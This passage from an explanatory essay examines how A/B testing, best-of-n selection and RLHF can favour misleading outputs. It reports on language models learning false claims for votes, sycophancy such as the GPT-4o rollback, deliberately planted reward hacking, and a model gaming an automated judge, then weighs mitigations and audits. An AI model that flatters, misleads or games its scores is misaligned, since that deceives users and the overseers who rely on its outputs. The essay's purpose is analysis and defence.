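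loss = −(average of log P(winning answer | prompt))

where P is the probability that the model gives to the winner. The formula treats a winner exactly as it would treat an answer by a human expert. It contains nothing about why the answer won, so the model learns the winner's accidental features along with the ones the audience liked.

When a user then asks a question, the model generates a single answer, with no alternatives to reject. The earlier selection still affects that answer because it changed the model's probabilities, even for prompts that nobody tested. Newsroom writers who copy past winners similarly change the pool of variants, but a model can learn from thousands of winners at once.

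Selection compounds over repeated rounds. Suppose training works perfectly, so the model's new answers are spread across the old ranking exactly as the winners were. A winner falls in the bottom fraction *U* of the old pool only if all *n* answers did, which has probability *U*ⁿ. A second round raises that to the power *n* again, so *k* rounds with *n* answers each select as strongly as a single choice from *n*ᵏ answers. Five rounds of four select as strongly as picking the best of 1,024, although the model writes only 20 answers per prompt. In the earlier worked example, where 20 percent of the pool misleads, selection that strong makes about 86 percent of winners misleading.

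Real training copies winners imperfectly, so a real round usually has a weaker effect than this. But training can also introduce false claims that no winner contained. If a model's winning pitches name the product's material, the model may learn to name a material every time, even when it doesn't know what the product is made of.

### Selling to a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The tasks were selling an electronics product from its Amazon description, campaigning for a candidate from a biography, and writing a social media post about a news article. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

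For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people then read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20, using a different life story for each. El and Zou trained the model on the message that the majority chose and the reasoning the model had written before that message. They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

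GPT-4o, a larger model, checked each message against its source to count false claims. The table gives the results of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50 percent means no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
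| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. Across all six, messages with a false claim rose from about 240 to about 285 out of 6,144. Only Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 41, is clearly too large to be chance. El and Zou ran the check three times, which shows how inconsistent the checker is but not how much the result would vary if they trained the model again.

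El and Zou also tried a method they call text feedback, which additionally trains the model to predict what the 20 people will think. This method won slightly more votes on average. With it, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 percent of the time, and 4.8 percent of the posts contained false claims. One post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80, but the article said at least 78.

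The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and the deception figure comes from Llama after text feedback. With rejection-sampling fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose 5.7 percent, which amounts to one or two extra pitches in 1,024. The "increase in sales" is a gain of 6.3 percentage points in simulated votes, not in actual purchases.

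### Did the false claims win the votes?

Most of Llama's improvement at sales came from pitches that the checker considered honest, although El and Zou describe their result as a bargain in which models trade good behaviour for competitive success, which suggests that the models won by misleading people. After training, 2.4 percent of Llama's sales pitches contained a misrepresentation. If all of those had won, and the honest pitches had won half the time, the win rate would have been 51.2 percent. The actual rate was 56.3 percent.

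The results for Qwen's sales pitches suggest the same thing. After training, the pitches misrepresented products more often but won no more votes, so the false claims may be a by-product of learning a livelier or more specific style. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description does not mention.

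The social media result is also hard to explain by selection alone. When the audience picks one of two posts, the share with false claims can at most double, from 1.7 to 3.3 percent, but Qwen reached 4.0 percent. With so few posts the excess could be chance, but the training itself could also have made the model less accurate. A model trained on posts picked at random would be a useful comparison, but the main results compare the trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other.

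### Limits of the audience and the fact-checker

The simulated people saw only the two messages, so they could not check a claim against the product description. Upworthy's visitors were in a similar position, since they clicked before they saw the article. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish invented claims.

One result was also tested on real people, who compared pitches by the untrained Llama with pitches by the version trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the simulation's 55.9 percent. This is good evidence that the simulated audience can predict which pitches people prefer, but it doesn't show whether the pitches misled them.

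El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more votes, but what they learned to say depended a good deal on the audience. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 percent on average, compared with 29 percent for the original audience. False claims in election messages did not change on average, but had risen by 25 percent for the original audience.

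The fact-checker is another source of doubt. It agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but only ten of those pitches were honest, far too few to rule out a checker that wrongly flags one honest pitch in 100. When only 1 or 2 percent of pitches contain a false claim, that error rate would produce about as many false flags as there are real cases. The checker can also flag a true detail because it is missing from the description, which may have happened with the silicone watch case.

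### Retraining models with known faults

Africa and Mani included the kind of comparison that would help here. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and deliberately gave models one of four faults before training them further:

- *reward hacking*, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored
- *emergent misalignment*, harmful behaviour that spreads to many subjects after training on one kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips
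- *spurious correlation*, which means relying on an irrelevant cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance
- sycophancy, which in this study meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem

The sycophantic models had learned from about 20 examples in which a user gave the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. Every user in those examples was right, but the models learned to agree rather than to check, and they went on to confirm wrong answers, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.

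In the experiment closest to an A/B test, each faulty model generated several answers to new prompts, and a separate, publicly available reward model picked the best. Africa and Mani then trained the faulty model on those answers and measured its fault again. They did this five times with each of four models, for a total of 20 runs per fault. In a comparison experiment, they trained the same four models on their own single most probable answer to each prompt, with no selection.

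| Fault | Runs where it fell, with selection | Average change (points) | Runs where it fell, no selection | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

In the experiment with selection, reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell, while a third fault rose. The reward model's choices probably had little to do with the two falls, because both faults fell just as much in the experiment without selection. Africa and Mani suggest that these faults are brittle and weaken when a model trains on its own answers, whatever those answers are. The fall in reward hacking was also too inconsistent across runs to be statistically significant.

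Sycophancy is the only fault whose average moved in different directions in the two experiments. That fits the earlier finding by Shapira and colleagues that reward models sometimes prefer agreement. The count of two in 20 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, though. It groups runs where sycophancy stayed the same with runs where it rose, and a model that already agreed every time could not have become more sycophantic. If selection had no effect, a gap as large as two runs versus six would still appear nearly a quarter of the time. The two experiments also generated their answers differently, so selection was not the only thing that changed.

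Africa and Mani's other selection methods had mixed effects on sycophancy. Training on the answer the model was most confident in raised sycophancy by 4.2 points on average. When a ranking model chose among answers produced in several different ways, sycophancy fell by 1.7 points.

They also prove a result much like the covariance identity and measure how closely faults tracked the scores. For the three selection methods they examined this way, the likelihood of a fault mostly differed by less than ten percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. Selecting by score would then change the rate of faults only slightly, which is consistent with the small differences in the table.

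Applying these numbers to commercial systems would be risky. Across five other training methods in the same study, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but did not rise in the version already trained with RLHF. Reward hacking usually fell in the smaller models but rose in all ten runs with the two 70-billion-parameter models.

### Choosing between finished models

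A company can also A/B test whole models. The variants are then models that generate text rather than fixed texts, and the winner goes on to generate answers that nobody saw during the test.

A test between finished models supplies very little information. Picking one of 27 models provides less than five bits, whereas El and Zou's training used a choice between two messages for each of 1,024 items, or up to 1,024 bits per task. The test can only favour one set of habits over another, and those habits must come from how people trained the models, so it can't shape the details of what a model writes. But the choice affects every answer users receive.

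### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes to training, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

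Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some of its expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI gave the positive signals from users more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

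Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of *The New York Times* reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025, reprinted in part in the blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*) that OpenAI narrowed many candidate models down to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the responses of a candidate called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off.

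The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. According to The Decoder's summary of the *Times* report, the team found HH too "sycophantic". If that is right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than it described.

This case fits the search view better than Credit Karma's or Amazon's does. People built every candidate, but by OpenAI's account nobody set out to make a model that flattered users, and nobody wrote the flattering answers. Selection also began before the A/B test, because the thumbs-up reward had already pushed the model toward answers that users liked. The test then compared finished candidates by a similar standard, so it was unlikely to catch a fault that the reward had encouraged.

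The case doesn't show that HH won because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's account gives no scores for the other candidates, and users may have liked HH for its memory or some other improvement. Sycophancy also doesn't always mislead. For example, a model can fuel a user's anger without changing any factual belief.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up has the same weakness as a click at Upworthy, because the user gives it right after reading the answer, before acting on any bad advice in it. Return visits take longer to measure, but they look the same whether a user found ChatGPT helpful or had come to depend on its praise.

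A small test can also miss rare harm. Suppose an update seriously misleads one user in 10,000. If 20,000 people try it before release, it would mislead only about two of them, which is too few to noticeably change an average. After release, it would mislead about 50,000 of the 500 million people who, by OpenAI's count, were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI reversed this change within days because it still had the previous model. Removing the underlying tendency toward sycophancy is harder. Experts told Fortune (2025) that it had no easy fix and was a concern for the whole industry.

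### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies can also test unreleased models on the public. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, and AI companies compete for the highest scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that work with images. Google had ten. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

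Some of the benefit of testing many versions is luck. To measure that luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and models from four other companies or teams could fit between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The site's operator, Arena, replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected margin of error. That is true, but a company that reports only its best score benefits from this error. If 27 identical versions each had a margin of about 20 points either way, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

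The researchers' simulations suggested large gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20. Arena estimates a much smaller gain of about 11 points from 50 tests, probably because it assumes more votes and therefore less noise. Arena objected that the researchers' figures depend on how much they assumed the versions would differ.

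Arena also argued that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to label its scores "provisional" until enough fresh votes had arrived. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that an earlier statement by the site had not addressed the incentive for companies to enter dozens of models and keep only the best score.

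New votes correct for luck but not for real differences between versions. If Meta released the version that visitors liked best out of 27, that version would stay popular however many new votes came in. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. The benefit depends on what voters reward. If they tend to prefer confident answers, including wrong ones, the most popular version may also be the most misleading.

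The study cannot settle this because it did not measure how accurate the private versions were. Its clearest example of something misleading is the leaderboard, since a reader who sees one score without knowing that it is the best of many will tend to overestimate the model. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one the public can use.

### Do votes reward wrong answers?

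An earlier experiment seemed to show that training on such votes teaches models to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. One of their reward models was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story.

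After training with that reward model, people accepted the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though its accuracy had barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7 percent of its answers before training and 70.2 percent after, although nobody had instructed the model to mislead.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced much of this result to faults in the set-up. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. According to a check by GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was given none of the story. The language model could therefore seldom find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize it,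 so training could improve only how convincing the argument sounded.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer Llama model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent (guessing would give 50). With shortened stories, the newer model stayed close to guessing, so most of the improvement came from access to the full stories. Once the model could find the right answers, training favoured them, even though the same kind of selection had previously favoured persuasive wrong ones.

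They reran only one of the original experiments and did not repeat the part with human judges. The repaired model still got 28 percent of its answers wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would believe those wrong answers.

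## How can selection be kept from favouring misleading variants?

Chandna and colleagues improved the training result mainly by giving the model full stories, without weakening the selection. A newsroom can likewise change what goes into a test. It can also change the metric, the number of variants or the scores, and check the winners afterwards.

### Screening the pool

A publisher can check variants before the test and remove those that mislead. In the worked example, 20 percent of the headlines in the pool are misleading. A check that catches nine in ten of these and passes every honest headline leaves 2 misleading headlines for every 80 honest ones, so 2.4 percent of the remaining pool is misleading. With four variants per test, at most 9 percent of winners would then mislead, compared with at most 59 percent without the check. If the remaining misleading headlines keep their advantage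 of one standard deviation, the share of winners that mislead falls from 38 percent to about 5 percent.

The same check gives less protection when the pool of variants is larger. With 25 variants, up to 46 percent of winners can be misleading, and with 100 the figure rises to as much as 92 percent. A developer who samples hundreds of answers therefore needs a far better check than a newsroom.

The misleading headlines that pass the check are also unlikely to be a random tenth. A fact-checker will usually notice a wrong number but may pass a true sentence that readers misunderstand. Wording subtle enough to fool the checker may fool readers too, so the headlines that pass could have a larger advantage than those the check removed. If they always beat honest headlines, the share of misleading winners reaches the 9 percent limit.

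Writers can also learn to get misleading headlines past the check. Suppose they reword each rejected headline without correcting the false impression, and submit it up to five times in all. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of passing, 41 percent of the misleading headlines eventually enter the test. Misleading headlines then make up 9 percent of the pool, and the limit for four variants rises to 32 percent.

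*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar case from a working AI system. One change to a model's standing instructions raised the share of its explanations accepted by an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new instructions had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi argues for keeping evidence of quality independent of the score. A newsroom could do this by running a second check on a sample of headlines and never showing the writers the results.

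### Changing the metric

In February 2014, Upworthy announced that it would judge its work mainly by "attention minutes", the time people spend with a story. It expected to lose some page views and called this "a tradeoff we're happy to make", according to Nieman Lab's *You won’t believe Upworthy’s new way of measuring audience engagement* (2014). Existing tools had not helped; one calculated that the average visitor spent 21 minutes on the site, which Upworthy did not believe.

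Upworthy's *Implementing Attention Minutes, Part 1* (2014) defines a page as having someone's attention if it is the active window and the person has recently clicked, scrolled, moved the mouse or touched the screen. In the example code, "recently" means within five seconds. A page also has attention whenever a video is playing on it, so the video's full playing time counts even if nobody is watching.

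The headline tests did not change when the company's goal did. The archive that Matias and colleagues published records clicks as the outcome of every test until April 2015, more than a year after the announcement. It has no column for attention. Editors could still consider attention when they wrote headlines or overrode a result.

The only measured change came later and had more than one possible cause. In March 2015, Upworthy's new editorial director, Amy O'Leary, clamped down on clickbait while also moving the staff from repackaging other sites' material to producing their own. AdExchanger's *Upworthy’s Original Content Pays Off* reports that the share of visitors who engaged with a story for at least 15 seconds rose from 71 percent that March to 80 percent in November. Monthly visitors fell from 16.7 million to about 13 million in May and June, then recovered to 20.9 million. Better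 stories could account for much of this, and nobody measured whether fewer headlines were misleading.

YouTube changed the metric that picks the winner. A video's creator can test up to three titles, thumbnails (preview pictures) or combinations of the two, and the option with the highest watch time wins. YouTube's help page, *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, says that a good title should also help people avoid videos they don't want. YouTube's blog adds that watch time includes both clicks and how long people stay, and that favouring clicks alone could produce clickbait. The reasoning is sound, but the help page gives no figures on how often watch time and clicks pick different winners, or on whether the winners mislead less.

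Choosing titles by total watch time works against a misleading one only if disappointed viewers leave early enough to cancel out the extra clicks. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two titles for the same video. The honest title draws 10 viewers who stay three minutes on average, for a total of 30 minutes. The misleading title draws 20 viewers who stay only two minutes on average because many feel cheated, but it still wins with a total of 40 minutes.

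Some false promises keep people watching. A viewer who expects an astonishing ending may wait for it through a dull video, while someone who knows what the video contains might find what they wanted and leave. Upworthy's co-founder conceded that the headline "His First Four Sentences Are Interesting. The Fifth Blew My Mind" was misleading, although the company defended it by pointing out that people had spent 14.2 million minutes with the story. Digiday found this defence persuasive and asked why readers would stay for an eight-minute video about health care if the headline had scammed them. The video may have been good enough to hold people who had come for something else.

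A metric that measures understanding would deal with the problem more directly. The gym with the "Join for $1" offer could ask new members how long the dollar price lasts and count only those who answer correctly. If the offer brings in 120 people and 40 answer incorrectly, it scores 80. A clearer offer that brings in 100 people, 5 of whom answer incorrectly, scores 95 and wins. A website that counts clicks would find this harder, because it would have to ask a sample of readers what they expected and would catch only the misunderstandings somebody thought to ask about.

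### Weakening selection

A publisher that can't find a better metric can rely less on the one it has. The table shows the effect this would have in the worked example. The last column gives the average gain in appeal over a random headline, as a share of the gain from a full four-variant test.

| Procedure | Winner misleads | Gain in appeal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one headline at random | 20% | 0% |
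| Test two, publish the best | 28% | 55% |
| Test four, pick one of the top two at random | 30% | 64% |
| Test three, publish the best | 34% | 82% |
| Test four, publish the best | 38% | 100% |

Every step that lowers the misleading share also loses clicks, including clicks that honest headlines would have won. Testing three variants instead of four loses relatively few clicks but lowers the misleading share only a little.

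Picking at random from the top options is a small version of an idea that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented in 2016. A *quantilizer* takes actions from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what a person would be likely to do, ranks them by how well they seem to serve a goal, and chooses at random from a top fraction, such as the best tenth. Taylor wanted AI systems to pursue a goal without taking the strange, extreme actions that a full search might find.

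MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a limit on this method's expected harm. Picking at random from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as under the ordinary distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. No other method with the same limit achieves more of the goal. Taking the best of ten draws also makes each option at most ten times as likely, but on a bell curve its winners average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for random picks from the top tenth.

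The quantilizer's guarantee is useful only if misleading headlines are rare to begin with. If 1 percent of the pool is misleading, at most 10 percent of the choices will be. If 20 percent is misleading, the limit is above 100 percent and rules out nothing, and in the worked example 55 percent of the top tenth is misleading. A quantilizer would therefore work best after a good screen has removed most misleading headlines. Its main advantage over picking the top-scoring headline comes in pools of hundreds or thousands, where a few extreme scores may be errors.

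MIRI adds that the method depends heavily on the choice of the ordinary distribution and behaves poorly in repeated games. Repetition would also be a problem in a newsroom, because the limit would double with each round if writers copied the headlines chosen from the top half.

Wahi objects more generally to relying on weak selection, because even a small change in what a system produces can favour a scoring error that is already common. If 20 percent of headlines are misleading and they always beat honest ones, a test with only two variants raises their share to 36 percent of the winners.

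### Correcting the score

Weaker selection gives up good variants along with bad ones. A penalty that applies only to misleading variants avoids this, if someone can tell which they are. Shapira and colleagues derived such a penalty for models that agree with users' false beliefs:

corrected reward = reward − λ × *A*

*A* is 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise, so λ is the number of points that agreement costs.

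To find λ, they used an idealized version of RLHF, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the training. Let *m*₁ be the average of this multiplier among answers that agree with the false belief, and *m*₀ its average among those that correct it. Then

λ = (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

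If 20 percent of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, *m*₁ is 3 and *m*₀ is 1, training without the penalty raises that share to 43 percent. With β = 1, the penalty is log 3, or about 1.1 points. It divides the multiplier of every agreeing answer by three, which brings the share back to 20 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way to stop agreement from increasing.

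The penalty only prevents an increase in wrong agreement. A model that wrongly agreed in a fifth of its answers before training will still do so afterwards, unless the developer sets a larger λ. Similarly, in the worked example, subtracting one standard deviation from the score of every misleading headline would cancel its advantage but leave 20 percent of winners misleading. A publisher that can identify these headlines would do better to remove them.

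Calculating a separate λ for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps agreement steady on average, though agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their own penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

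The difficulty is measuring *A*. The developer has to know when the user is wrong, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. During training, the developer can use questions with known answers. A detector must also recognize agreement that a model expresses only through emphasis or omission. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy, and that optimizing against it risks exploiting its errors.

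In the same example, suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, regardless of the answer's reward. The missed answers are not penalised, so the share of agreeing answers ends up at 23 percent instead of 20, which is tolerable. But if stronger training raises *m*₁ to 100, the share reaches 73 percent, and nearly all of these are answers that the detector missed. A detector that works well under light training can therefore fail under heavy training even if its accuracy stays the same.

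### Trusting high scores less

Several recent methods for best-of-n sampling don't try to detect a particular fault. They treat very high scores with suspicion instead.

Khalaf and colleagues call their approach hedging. In one version, *soft best-of-n*, the software picks one of *n* answers at random but favours high scores. An answer that scores one point more than another is e^λ times as likely to be picked, where λ is now a setting that controls how much the score matters. At λ = 0 every answer has the same chance, and at very large values the software always picks the top scorer. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the λ at which true quality and score rank have zero covariance among the returned answers. Below that λ, relying more on the score still improves quality.

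In an artificial example where the scores were wrong only for the top 5 percent of answers, hedging improved average quality by about 10 percent over ordinary best-of-n sampling with around 50 or more answers. In tests with trained reward models, it matched the best quality that ordinary sampling achieved at any *n* and avoided the decline that followed at larger *n*. Where a reward model always favoured worse answers, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score. Finding the best setting requires answers with trustworthy quality ratings. If the judge supplying those ratings is itself fooled by confident mistakes, hedging will preserve them.

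Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proposed a method that accepts or rejects sampled answers partly at random, which limits how far the selected answers can drift from the model's usual ones. They proved that the quality of the selected answers does not fall as *n* grows, and it held steady on school mathematics questions where best-of-n sampling got worse. They also proved that errors in the reward model can cause some loss of quality that no selection method can avoid, however much computing time it uses. According to Yu and colleagues, the method seldom beats best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen *n*. Its main benefit is that picking too large an *n* does less damage.

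Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual answers, a method they call *caution*. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the error from each answer's reward. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers at *n* = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
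|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Caution helped on all three sets, although the network had trained only on GSM8K questions. The wrong answer about Sarah's laundry dropped from first to 996th out of 1,000. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, which means much of the benefit there came from no longer trusting an unreliable score.

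But a typical answer can be false. Caution partly rewarded the expected format, which the laundry answer lacked. Common misconceptions and agreement with the user are also typical, so caution could fail to penalize them while penalizing an unusual but correct answer. A newsroom that marked down unfamiliar headlines in the same way would favour the style its writers already used, even if that style misled readers.

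*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects answers for each prompt, based on the shape of the upper tail of the scores, which it estimates from the highest-scoring answers. Unlike HedgeTune, it does not need quality ratings. However, the scores alone do not show whether the top answers are good or only look good.

### Auditing winners

To check whether any of these measures work, a publisher can compare the share of misleading variants among winners with their share among all entries. In the worked example, an audit would find 38 percent among the winners and 20 percent among the entries. The 18-point difference, which is the left side of the covariance identity, is how much the test added to the share of misleading variants. If both shares were 38 percent, the test would have added nothing, and the publisher would need to look at its writers instead.

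The auditor has to give each test equal weight when comparing the share of misleading variants among winners with the share among all variants tested. Suppose one test has two honest variants and another has ten misleading ones. Ten of the 12 variants are misleading, or 83 percent, but only one of the two winners is, or 50 percent. Testing seems to have reduced the misleading share, although neither test offered a choice between honest and misleading variants. Averaging the two tests' misleading shares, 0 and 100 percent, gives 50 percent, the same as the share among winners.

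For Upworthy, an auditor could separate three decisions:

| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Variants that ran in a test, against all drafts | The editors' first cut |
| Top scorers, against all variants in the same test | The click counts |
| Published headlines, against top scorers | The editors' overrides |

The archive includes the unused drafts, the clicks and a column marking the variant editors chose, but an auditor would still have to judge which headlines misled readers. If editors disliked a result and ran a new test, the archive lists it separately, so the auditor would also have to match the two tests by their wording. Few companies keep even these records unless someone requires them to, as the FTC did with Credit Karma.

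An effect as large as the one in the worked example would show up in about 30 tests, but detecting a rise from 20 to 22 percent would take more than 2,000. Labelling mistakes make an effect harder to detect. If the people labelling the variants catch 80 percent of misleading ones and wrongly flag 10 percent of honest ones, the measured difference shrinks from 18 points to about 13. The labellers must not know which variants won, or their expectations about the result could create a difference where none exists. Even then, an audit will understate the problem if the most successful misleading headlines also fool the labellers.

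AI developers can audit best-of-n sampling more easily, because software can save every rejected answer. A large *n* favours the answers with the highest scores, so Gui and colleagues compare the accuracy of those answers with the average accuracy for the same prompts. If the top answers are less accurate, the researchers use half of the data to choose a limit on *n* and the other half to check that the limit helps.

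Such failures were rare in public data on 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, and all involved writing code. That is more reassuring than the results of Yu and colleagues, who found declines on all three of their question sets, but the public data had only 32 answers per prompt, compared with their 512. Gui and colleagues prove that no audit can rule out a decline at values of *n* larger than the pool it examined.

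They also showed how much can depend on the reward model's input. When one reward model scored answers to mathematics problems together with the questions, accuracy peaked at *n* = 64 and showed no clear decline up to 256. When it scored the same answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at *n* = 4 and had fallen by six percentage points at 256.

An audit of a single period can also miss how earlier tests changed the pool of variants. In the example where writers copy winners and each round doubles the odds that a variant misleads, 30 percent of variants mislead after three rounds, and 46 percent of the next winners do. An auditor who saw only that round would attribute 16 of those 46 percentage points to the test and the other 30 to the writers. An auditor who also had the first drafts would find that only 5 percent of them misled.
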